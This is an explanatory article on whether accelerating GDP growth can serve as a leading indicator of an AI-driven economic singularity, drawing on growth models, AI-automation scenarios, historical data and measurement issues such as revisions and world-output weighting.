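# Leading indicators of an AI-driven economic singularity: can accelerating GDP growth give early warning?

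## What an economic singularity is and what would count as an early signal

An economic singularity is a hypothetical change in which economic growth rises far above any rate in the historical record, and keeps rising, because machines take over people's work. The economist Robin Hanson used the term "singularity" in his 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* to mean a period of extremely rapid growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes how information technology and artificial intelligence (AI) could improve until they cross some boundary, after which each improvement speeds up the next and growth climbs sharply across the whole economy.

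The idea of an economic singularity rests on the fact that firms can manufacture machines but not workers. If machines could do nearly everything workers do, an economy could spend its output on more machines, which would produce more output to spend on still more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models of this loop and finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

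Others are more doubtful. Nordhaus ran tests, mostly on American data, and concluded that no singularity was near. Davidson (2021) judged explosive growth before 2100 plausible but far from certain, and stagnation plausible too, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy.

The technological singularity is a related hypothesis about the intelligence of machines, not the output of economies. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but sets the economic version aside as a weaker claim that merits serious consideration. Matthew Barnett, commenting online below Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper, saw no real distinction between the two, since economists generally hold that innovation is the main cause of long-run growth. The distinction matters for using GDP as a warning,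 though, because machines can improve enormously without faster output growth. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American productivity growth slowed after 1970.

### The basic quantities

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that US GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% that quarter, while real GDP grew at 4.3%; the difference was due to inflation. An annual rate is how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace, so real GDP grew by about 1.1% in those three months. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of every country's GDP.

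The growth rate is the yearly proportional change in real GDP. Economists often calculate it with logarithms, because equal percentage changes are equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so the slope of the line is the growth rate. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton multiplies the quarterly change in the natural logarithm of real GDP by 400 (100 to convert it to per cent and four for the quarters in a year). By this measure, US growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947.

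Output can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked, measures only the second. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that labour productivity in the US nonfarm business sector rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. Workers may produce more per hour only because they have more equipment, so economists also estimate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Nordhaus estimated that US TFP grew by 1.0% a year for 2000–14.

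The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. It should rise if machines replaced labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47% or so overstates what owners of capital earn, since it includes items such as depreciation. Trammell and Korinek use a capital share of 33% in one of their calculations.

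The last item is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2, and machines take a larger share of costs. If firms use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and the machines' share shrinks. Nordhaus found that estimates for capital and labour are near 1 and cannot be reliably distinguished from it. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing a value no higher than 1. In both accounts, a value above 1 would let cheap machines drive growth by themselves.

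### Three meanings of "second derivative"

A derivative is a rate of change, and a second derivative is the rate of change of that rate. "The second derivative of GDP growth" can mean three different quantities, and only one of them is much use for detecting an acceleration early.

Some people use "accelerating growth" to mean that the second derivative of GDP is positive, so the yearly increase in dollars keeps getting bigger. This is true of any economy growing at a steady rate, because the same percentage of a larger economy is more dollars. If Y is real GDP, g is its growth rate, and g′ is the rate at which g is changing, then the second derivative of Y is (g² + g′)Y. Under steady growth, g′ is zero and the second derivative is g²Y, which is positive. At 3% growth, g² is 0.0009, so the second derivative stays positive even if the growth rate falls by nearly 0.09 percentage points a year.

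The useful quantity is g′, the rate of change of the growth rate g. Because g is the first derivative of the logarithm of GDP, g′ is the second derivative. It is zero when growth is steady and positive only when growth speeds up. "Growth acceleration" here always means g′.

Read literally, however, the phrase means the second derivative of the growth rate, which measures whether the acceleration is itself increasing. The three measures behave differently in a hypothetical economy whose GDP starts at 1,000. Its growth rate is 3% for three years, rises by one percentage point a year for the next three, and then stays at 6%.

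| Year | Real GDP | Yearly increase | Change in the increase (second derivative of GDP) | Growth rate | Change in the growth rate (second derivative of log GDP) | Change in that change (second derivative of the growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030.0 | 30.0 | – | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 1,060.9 | 30.9 | +0.9 | 3% | 0 | – |
| 3 | 1,092.7 | 31.8 | +0.9 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,136.4 | 43.7 | +11.9 | 4% | +1 | +1 |
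| 5 | 1,193.3 | 56.8 | +13.1 | 5% | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,264.9 | 71.6 | +14.8 | 6% | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1,340.7 | 75.9 | +4.3 | 6% | 0 | −1 |

In this example, the second derivative of GDP is positive in every year for which it can be calculated, even when the growth rate is constant. The change in the growth rate becomes positive in year 4, stays positive while growth is speeding up, and returns to zero in year 7. The literal reading, the second derivative of the growth rate, is positive for only one year and returns to zero while growth is still speeding up. It then turns negative in a year when the economy is growing as fast as it ever has.

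Thorstad makes the same point about machine intelligence by distinguishing absolute from relative growth. Going from 1 to 2 is the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3, and the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, while hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises so fast that the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, accelerates in both.

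### A jump in growth, or growth that keeps rising

In year 7 of the table, growth has risen from 3% to 6% and stopped there. Another difficulty is deciding whether such a rise was the start of a singularity. In a May 2024 comment below Harris's summary, Thorstad distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher level, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps changing. An economy that moves to 10% growth a year and stays there has accelerated, but its growth is exponential again and no longer accelerating. Trammell and Korinek illustrate accelerating growth with robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

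The two paths look the same while the growth rate is still climbing. In year 5 or 6 of the table, a statistician can't tell from the GDP figures that the rate will stop climbing at 6%. So accelerating growth can show that something has changed well before it can show which kind of change it was.

Most published thresholds set a level of growth without requiring that growth still be rising. Any growth rate g converts to a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

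| Who | What has to happen | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Roughly today's pace) | – | 3% | 23 years |
| Christiano | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | 19%, later 100% | 4 years, later 1 year |
| Nordhaus | Economic growth crosses 20% a year | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Cotton-Barratt | The economy grows more than tenfold in a decade | 26% | 3.0 years |
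| Davidson | GWP grows by more than 30% a year | 30% | 2.6 years |

Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested the threshold of tenfold growth in a decade in the same online discussion, deliberately choosing a figure that is modest for a singularity prediction but extreme by any other standard. Davidson also reports that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI using GWP growth of about 20% to 30% a year.

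The AI researcher Paul Christiano's entry differs from the others in the table because it defines a "slow takeoff" of AI by the order of events. Output must complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and likewise an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%). Christiano set out the condition in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which the research group AI Impacts quotes in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). People dispute whether output is the right measure of a takeoff, but this is the only rule in the table that includes a warning, since it requires a period of very fast growth before growth becomes much faster still.

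The level thresholds are fairly close together, and all of them are far above economists' forecasts. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per head would average below 5% a year up to 2100. The survey included growth rates for the twentieth century, but no information about earlier growth or advanced AI.

### The long record

That longer record does contain a large acceleration. In the estimates that Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the next about 500, and a naive extrapolation puts 30% growth only a few decades away. But GDP per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson gives this steady trend more weight for the near future, because its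 data are more recent and more reliable, and gives the long acceleration more weight over longer horizons.

The two sides of the online discussion disagreed about what historical growth estimates mean. Jaime Sevilla held that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called that deeply misleading, because humanity had moved from slower to faster modes of growth, none of which was itself accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounded very much like saying growth had accelerated over time. Estimates centuries apart can't show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps, and Greenblatt seems right that over a long enough span the difference hardly matters. But it does matter for early warning, because a sudden step to faster growth may come without the notice that smooth acceleration gives.

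AI Impacts applied Christiano's condition to this history by checking whether GWP had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found two apparent exceptions. GWP probably broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. It then doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Since then, each faster doubling has followed a moderately fast one, including during the Industrial Revolution.

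### Leading indicators and how they fail

A leading indicator is a statistic that moves before the event it is used to predict, as building permits rise before construction does. A coincident indicator moves with the event, as employment roughly does with output, and a lagging indicator moves after it.

Growth acceleration fits awkwardly in the first group because the singularity is itself a rise in growth. An increase from 3% to 5% would be more the start of the singularity than a sign preceding it. Acceleration can lead only relative to some later point, such as Nordhaus's 20%, and the amount of warning depends on how fast growth rises. If growth rose by one percentage point a year, it would reach 5% fifteen years before 20%. If it doubled every year, the warning would be two years, minus the time it takes to publish the figures and for people to believe them.

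An indicator can give a false alarm by signalling an event that does not follow. *FAI's kurzweilomics revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, provides an example. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns implied that the US economy should grow by 3.5% a year or more from about 2002. Between 2002 and 2024, growth passed that mark only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the COVID-19 recession. Using 3.5% growth as an early signal would have produced a false alarm both times.

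Quarterly figures are worse because they swing widely and are later revised. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows US growth rising from an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then falling to 0.2% by the fourth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% and a month later at 4.3%. Growth in the second quarter was 2.2%, so the revision raised the measured acceleration from 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points. When the first estimate came out, Econbrowser traced the largest change from the previous quarter to inventories, the goods that firms have made but not yet sold, which have little to do with machines replacing labour.

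Real growth, as well as noise, can cause false alarms. Sevilla pointed out that China grew by 10% a year or more in the 2000s, which was real and lasting growth, but China was catching up with richer countries. A real acceleration can also end. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth had been speeding up, but it then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

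An indicator can also miss the event, either by not moving at all or by moving too late for anyone to act. National accounts might not count much of what AI produces, or the alarm threshold might be so high that growth reaches it only when the change is already obvious. A 20% threshold would have produced no false alarms for the United States since 1947, but it would also give no early warning, because Nordhaus's singularity starts at 20%. A lower threshold would give more time to act but also more false alarms like those of 2004 and 2021. The record since 1947 gives a fair idea of how often those would occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often a rule would miss a real singularity, because no modern economy has been through one.

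## What growth models predict before a singularity

Growth models differ on how GDP would behave in the years before an economic singularity. In some, the growth rate rises by a fraction of a percentage point a year for decades, while in others it goes from ordinary to unbounded in six years. Much of the difference depends on how quickly machines improve and how much the work that still needs people holds back the rest.

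### Machines in place of workers

Nordhaus starts from a textbook growth model. Output, Y, depends on labour, L, and capital, K, which in this model means computers, software and other information technology. Labour grows at a constant rate n. Technical progress raises the productivity of each unit of capital at a constant rate h, so effective capital (K multiplied by its productivity) grows faster than K. People save a fixed fraction s of output and invest it in more capital, which depreciates at a rate δ, so K grows at the rate sY/K − δ.

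The growth rate of output is then a weighted average of the growth of effective capital and the growth of labour:

g = α(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals the capital share. How α changes as machines improve depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero and g falls towards n. Output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce, and output per head stops growing, however fast computers improve.

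If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays constant. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so g can replace sY/K − δ in the equation, which gives g = n + hα/(1 − α). With a capital share of one third, h of 10% and a constant workforce, long-run growth is fast, at 5% a year, but it doesn't accelerate.

If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1. Labour then stops being a constraint, and the growth rate rises without limit.

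Nordhaus simulated this last case with an elasticity of 1.25, h of 10% and constant labour. Growth exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years, and it passed 20% a year around when the capital share passed 80%. The paper plots the path but doesn't tabulate it, so the figures below are worked out from its equations. They assume a starting capital share of one third, initial growth of 5% and no depreciation, and therefore only approximate the published graph.

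| Year | Capital share | Growth rate | Average yearly rise in growth over the previous decade (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5.0% | – |
| 10 | 40% | 6.1% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 48% | 7.7% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 56% | 9.8% | 0.21 |
| 40 | 65% | 12.8% | 0.30 |
| 50 | 74% | 17.6% | 0.48 |
| 60 | 83% | 25.8% | 0.82 |
| 70 | 91% | 41.8% | 1.60 |

On this path, growth takes about 30 years to double from 5% to 10%. An observer would have decades of notice, but in the first decade the growth rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. The capital share moves much more, by seven percentage points over the same decade.

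With constant labour, wages grow at g divided by the elasticity, or 0.8 times as fast as output. Workers therefore get richer every year even as their share of output shrinks. In Nordhaus's own run, wage growth reaches 200% a year by year 80. Because average wages keep rising, watching for them to fall would not detect this kind of singularity.

Near the end of the path there is a neat formula for the acceleration. Once α is close to 1, output is proportional to effective capital, so Y/K grows at the rate h. Leaving out depreciation, the growth equation becomes

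g = h + s(Y/K)

The first term is constant and the second grows at the rate h, so the growth rate rises each year by

g′ = h × s(Y/K) = h(g − h)

If h is 10%, a growth rate of 20% a year would rise by one percentage point a year, and a growth rate of 30% would rise by two. The part of growth above h doubles every seven years. But g is always larger than h in this formula, so it applies only to an economy that is already growing at more than 10% a year. It can't be used to judge whether a rise from 2% to 3% is the start of a singularity. Even in year 60 of the table, it overstates the acceleration because output still depends partly on workers.

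The 70-year estimate also depends heavily on the inputs. A 10% yearly improvement in all capital is a generous assumption, and Nordhaus notes that slower growth in capital would make the wait much longer.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Growth can also accelerate because a richer economy does more research. Nordhaus describes an older family of models in which society spends a fixed fraction of output on invention, and the amount of new knowledge each year is proportional to that spending raised to a power β. With a constant workforce, output is proportional to knowledge. The growth rate is then proportional to output raised to the power β − 1, which means that it changes by

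g′ = (β − 1)g²

If β is 1, growth is steady. If β is 2, doubling the research budget quadruples the flow of new knowledge, and the formula becomes g′ = g². Its solution is g = 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is the date when output becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. The time remaining is 1/g, so it can be calculated from the growth rate alone.

| Growth rate | Years until the singularity | Rise in growth per year (percentage points) |
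|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.04 |
| 3% | 33 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 5 | 4.00 |

Nobody could detect the acceleration in the top row. A hyperbolic economy that starts at 2% growth adds half a percentage point to its growth rate in the first ten years, and one that starts at 1.6% adds less. A single monthly revision to US GDP can be larger than that. At 10% growth, the acceleration is 25 times as large as at 2% and should be clear within two or three years, but a hyperbolic economy growing that fast is only ten years from the singularity.

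Growth takes about 54 years to rise from 5% to 20% in the simulated machine economy and 15 years in the hyperbolic one. The machine economy's growth rate rises without limit, but its output is finite at every date, whereas hyperbolic output becomes infinite at T. Real output cannot become infinite, so T is best read as the date by which something outside the model has to interrupt this growth path.

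Economists have mostly not taken the hyperbolic version seriously. Nordhaus says this is because productivity growth has not accelerated in recent years and because the model leaves out diminishing returns to research.

### Automated research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether automating research could make up for diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

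A version with a single technology shows how the condition works. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology leads, through both loops, to a% more research. Suppose also that the next improvement of the same size needs b% more research than the last one did. If output grows in step with technology, then

g′ = (a − b)g²

Growth is steady when a equals b, fades when a is smaller, and is hyperbolic when a is larger. For the US economy as a whole, b appears to be large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 3.1 from earlier research. A value that high slows growth heavily when the researchers are human, because better technology doesn't by itself produce three times as many scientists. Software that does research is easier to scale, because a better version can be copied and a richer economy can buy more chips to run it.

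Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years.

Six years is very short compared with the paths above. If GDP growth followed a hyperbola that started at 2% and reached infinity six years later, it would be 2.4% after one year, 3% after two, 4% after three, 6% after four and 12% after five. Rich countries grow by 3% or 4% in good years, so a cautious statistician might not call the growth unusual until two years before the end. This example probably overstates how useful GDP is as an indicator. Software research is a small part of the economy, so in a model with several sectors, early gains could build up there for some time before total output changed much.

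### Bottlenecks

The case against explosive growth starts from the observation that an economy needs many things at once. Nordhaus notes that consumers may love their iPhones but still need food, which the phones can't supply.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, begins with a simple model in which automation raises growth. Each task uses labour until it is automated, and capital afterwards. Long-run growth in output per worker equals the growth of technology divided by 1 − α, where α is the share of automated tasks, weighted by importance. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising α from one third to one half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%, and an α of 0.9 gives 10%. People have been automating tasks for 200 years, so the model implies that growth and the capital share should have risen steadily during the twentieth century, but neither did.

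Their explanation for the missing acceleration draws on William Baumol's "cost disease". When an industry's productivity rises quickly, as in farming, its products become cheap and its share of GDP shrinks. Spending moves to industries that improve slowly, including many services. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues show that such an economy can keep growing at a constant rate, with a capital share well below 100%, even when automation is nearly complete. The same reasoning applies to research, where a few steps that machines can't do could prevent an explosion.

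*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks that limit total output weak links. In its model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, so even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would be no larger than the output of that one task.

This effect is so strong that if machines could perform half of all tasks without limit and at no cost, the economy would become only four times as large, assuming that all tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output doubles once because half the work no longer takes any resources, and again because the displaced workers move to the other half, which then has twice as many people. Spread over 30 years, that fourfold increase is growth of 4.7% a year. The ceiling is twice today's output if machines do 30% of tasks and a hundred times if they do 90%,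 so most of the gain comes from the last tasks. Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft: going from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, and going from one to none makes it infinite.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their TFP growth through 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. The estimate depends on a measurement they call heroic, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated and when.

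The model then lets automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. From a start near 2%, that is a rise of about a hundredth of a percentage point a year, too small for any statistical test to detect. In a more extreme version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, growth does not explode until machines have taken over the last weak links. Both sets of numbers are preliminary.

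In Nordhaus's model, a singularity requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti get a singularity with an elasticity below 1, because theirs is between tasks, and machines can completely replace workers within any one task. As firms automate more tasks, capital and labour become easier to substitute than either the task elasticity or past data would suggest. A low measured elasticity is therefore evidence about the tasks automated so far, but much weaker evidence about what happens when few tasks are left to automate.

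Bottlenecks also don't exclude a burst of very fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes results that surprised the research group from GATE, its simulation model of AI automation. Growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, though exceeding 30% growth required automating 50% to 70%. In the weak-link arithmetic above, automating 30% of tasks can at most double output, but that leaves room for growth of 20% a year for nearly four years. GDP figures from those years would look like the beginning of a singularity, but growth would then fall back. Davidson and colleagues go further and find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

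Both sides accept that tasks machines can't do would limit growth, but they disagree about how long such tasks will remain, and growth models can't determine that.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think the limits on growth will last for a while. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and believe an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They were responding to predictions from inside the AI industry, such as 10% to 15% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner.

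They accept that a textbook model can produce an explosion from innocent-looking inputs. But they argue that double-digit growth needs five things to be true together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of shifting to work that still needs humans or to scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
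4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy large amounts of economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition is Baumol's argument again. Most growth models leave out the third because they assume that everything the economy produces is sold.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Most people, if asked how much richer people will be in 15 years, would probably give a figure that implies much slower growth than they would have predicted directly. This is a useful check on intuition, but intuition formed when growth was 2% is a poor guide to whether growth can rise above that rate. Moll and Imas have also bet money that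 US real GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

The list is a good guide to what could go wrong, but the claim that all five conditions must hold seems too strong. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% with a constant rate of technical progress and no automated research. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, US growth reaches 15.4% a year although AI speeds up the discovery of ideas only slightly, from 1.67% a year to 2.02%. Very fast automation of existing work accounts for nearly all of the increase in growth. With automated research, growth can keep accelerating after there is no existing work left to automate.

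### The range a detector has to tell apart

Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and published them in September 2026. Anton Korinek also worked on Davidson and colleagues' simulation, and his co-author Charles Jones worked on both bottleneck papers, so the scenarios don't come from only one side of the argument. The scenarios cover the US economy up to the start of 2030 and have no probabilities attached.

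Each scenario combines assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it improves productivity and how often it works without a person. By the paper's estimates, AI could affect about 14% of work in mid-2026, and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030 that share reaches 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
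|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Capital share | 40.0% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

If growth starts near 2% in mid-2026, it accelerates until 2030 by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a year in the modest scenario, 1 point in the substantial one and almost 4 in the extreme one. Growth in the substantial scenario rises above the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, the acceleration would be unmistakable by 2030, and Moll and Imas would be close to losing their bet.

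Early warning is difficult because all three scenarios start from the same estimates in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's muted effects on the labour market so far are equally consistent with a future in which AI matters little and with the first stage of the extreme scenario. GDP growth in 2026 is no better for distinguishing the two. The model also leaves out business cycles, so recessions and booms would make the actual paths harder to distinguish.

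None of these paths is a singularity, not even the one that reaches 15.4%. The model leaves out any feedback from new ideas to further automation. It also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so physical work still limits the pace of research. The range of work AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off when it covers all cognitive work, so growth would have to slow again some time after 2030 unless something outside the model, such as capable robots, kept it going. An alarm set at 10% growth would go off in the extreme scenario, correctly indicating that the economy had changed radically. To know whether growth would keep rising, an observer would need evidence about whether machines had also begun to do the research and the physical work.

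## Choosing the series: the world or one country, total output or output per hour

A growth signal can track the world or a single country, and it can measure total output, output per head, output per hour or total factor productivity (TFP). Each choice avoids some false alarms but allows others.

### World output

World output includes every country, so it should stay the same when a company moves its profits from the United States to Ireland, even though Irish GDP rises and American GDP falls. A boom in a small country barely affects world output. Several definitions of explosive growth also refer to world output, including Davidson's 30% threshold.

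No agency measures world output directly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) averages countries' real growth rates, giving larger economies more weight. To compare the sizes of economies, it can convert their currencies at market exchange rates, at which banks trade currencies, or at purchasing power parity (PPP), the rates at which a basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. Rent and haircuts are cheap in poor countries, so PPP gives these countries more weight than market rates do.

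The IMF put world growth in 2025 at 3.4% with countries weighted at purchasing power parity (PPP) and 2.9% with countries weighted at market exchange rates in its April outlook (IMF, 2026). Advanced economies grew by 1.9% on either basis, while emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% at PPP and 4.3% at market rates. These figures imply that the poorer group has about 60% of the weight at PPP and about 40% at market rates. If growth in advanced economies rose by two points and nothing else changed, world growth would rise by 0.8 points at PPP and 1.2 points at market rates. Market rates therefore give a clearer signal if rich countries automate first, although PPP is better for comparing living standards.

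Market exchange rates fluctuate, so the IMF bases those weights on the average of three years of dollar GDP. Adding up every country's GDP in current dollars would be worse. If the currencies of countries that produce a fifth of world output rose by 10% against the dollar, GWP in dollars would rise by 2% even if no country produced more.

World figures also arrive late. The IMF publishes its full *World Economic Outlook* (2026) only twice a year, in spring and autumn, with shorter updates in between. Its quarterly world series leaves out about a tenth of world output. Many poorer countries estimate what small farms and street traders produce from occasional surveys. Forecasts can be wrong even for large economies. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the IMF raised its figure for India's 2025 growth by one percentage point.

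The figure for world growth was revised too. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected that growth would slow from 3.3% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2025. Six months later the 2025 figure was 3.4%, and by October 2026 it was 3.5%, according to the Xinhua report *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, 2026). Unless the IMF has raised its 2024 figure by as much, growth accelerated in 2025 instead of slowing. The total revision of 0.3 percentage points is almost three times the yearly acceleration in the first decade of Nordhaus's simulated path.

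Many things besides AI affect world growth. 耿 and 刘 also reported an IMF estimate that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could take 0.9 percentage points off world growth in 2026, before other oil supplies made up part of the loss.

### Acceleration without any country accelerating

World growth can rise even if no country's growth rate does. Suppose one bloc produces 20% of world output and grows by 8% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2%. World growth starts at 3.2%. The bloc's share of output increases each year, so world growth rises towards 8%.

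| Year | Fast bloc's share of world output | World growth, current weights | World growth, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 31% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 44% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 58% | 5.5% | 3.2% |

This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from a change in the mix. If w is the fast bloc's share and the two growth rates, g₁ and g₂, are constant, then world growth changes by

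g′ = w(1 − w)(g₁ − g₂)²

At the start of the example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.06², or about 0.06 percentage points a year. It peaks at 0.09 points when each bloc produces half of world output. With many countries, the formula becomes the weighted variance of their growth rates, which is never negative. World growth therefore tends to accelerate whenever countries keep growing at different rates. The effect is about as large as the early acceleration in some of the growth models. For example, Korinek and colleagues' modest AI scenario adds about 0.1 points a year to US growth.

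Fixed weights remove the composition effect. If each country's share in a base year is used to average growth in every year, the average can rise only if growth rises somewhere. The weights eventually stop resembling the world economy, so a statistician can instead hold them fixed for each pair of neighbouring years and update them before comparing the next pair.

The 2000s are a natural test because China's share of world output was rising quickly. As a rough illustration, suppose China began the decade with 7% of world output at PPP and grew by 10% a year, while other countries together grew by 3%. By the end, China's share would be almost 13%, and world growth would have risen from 3.5% to 3.9%. Fixed weights would remove all of that 0.4-point rise, but not the effect of faster growth within China. With China's weight fixed at 10%, a five-point rise in its growth would still add half a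 point to the world figure, whether or not AI caused it.

### Why leading economies may show it first

Countries don't adopt technology at the same time. In a technical note for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models how long the delay might be. Firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Machines get cheaper everywhere, but in poorer countries wages are lower and machines cost more to run, because loans are expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. Automation therefore starts to pay later. If D is the delay, h is the time machine costs take to halve and R is how many times worse the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country, then

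D = h × log₂(R)

If machine costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times worse, the delay is about ten years.

Latham-Proença uses ten years as the central value and checks it against earlier estimates by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença allows a few more years because poorer countries also use new technology less intensively, but notes that these delays come from technologies with ordinary payoffs and that a growth explosion might give countries a reason to move faster.

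The note's central scenario assumes that leading economies fully automate over 15 years and their growth rises from 2% to 18%. The scenario can show how much the delay would weaken a world series, though it is not a forecast. The figures below come from its equations. The last column gives half the weight to the leading economies and half to the poorer ones.

| Years since the start | Leading economies | Poorer economies | World |
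|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| 15 | 18.0% | 4.9% | 11.4% |

In the first ten years, world growth accelerates only half as much as growth in the leading economies. Growth in the leading group is two percentage points above its starting rate after about four and a half years, and world growth takes almost two years longer to rise as much. Relying on the world series would therefore lose almost two years of warning, which is a lot in a scenario where growth reaches 12% by year ten.

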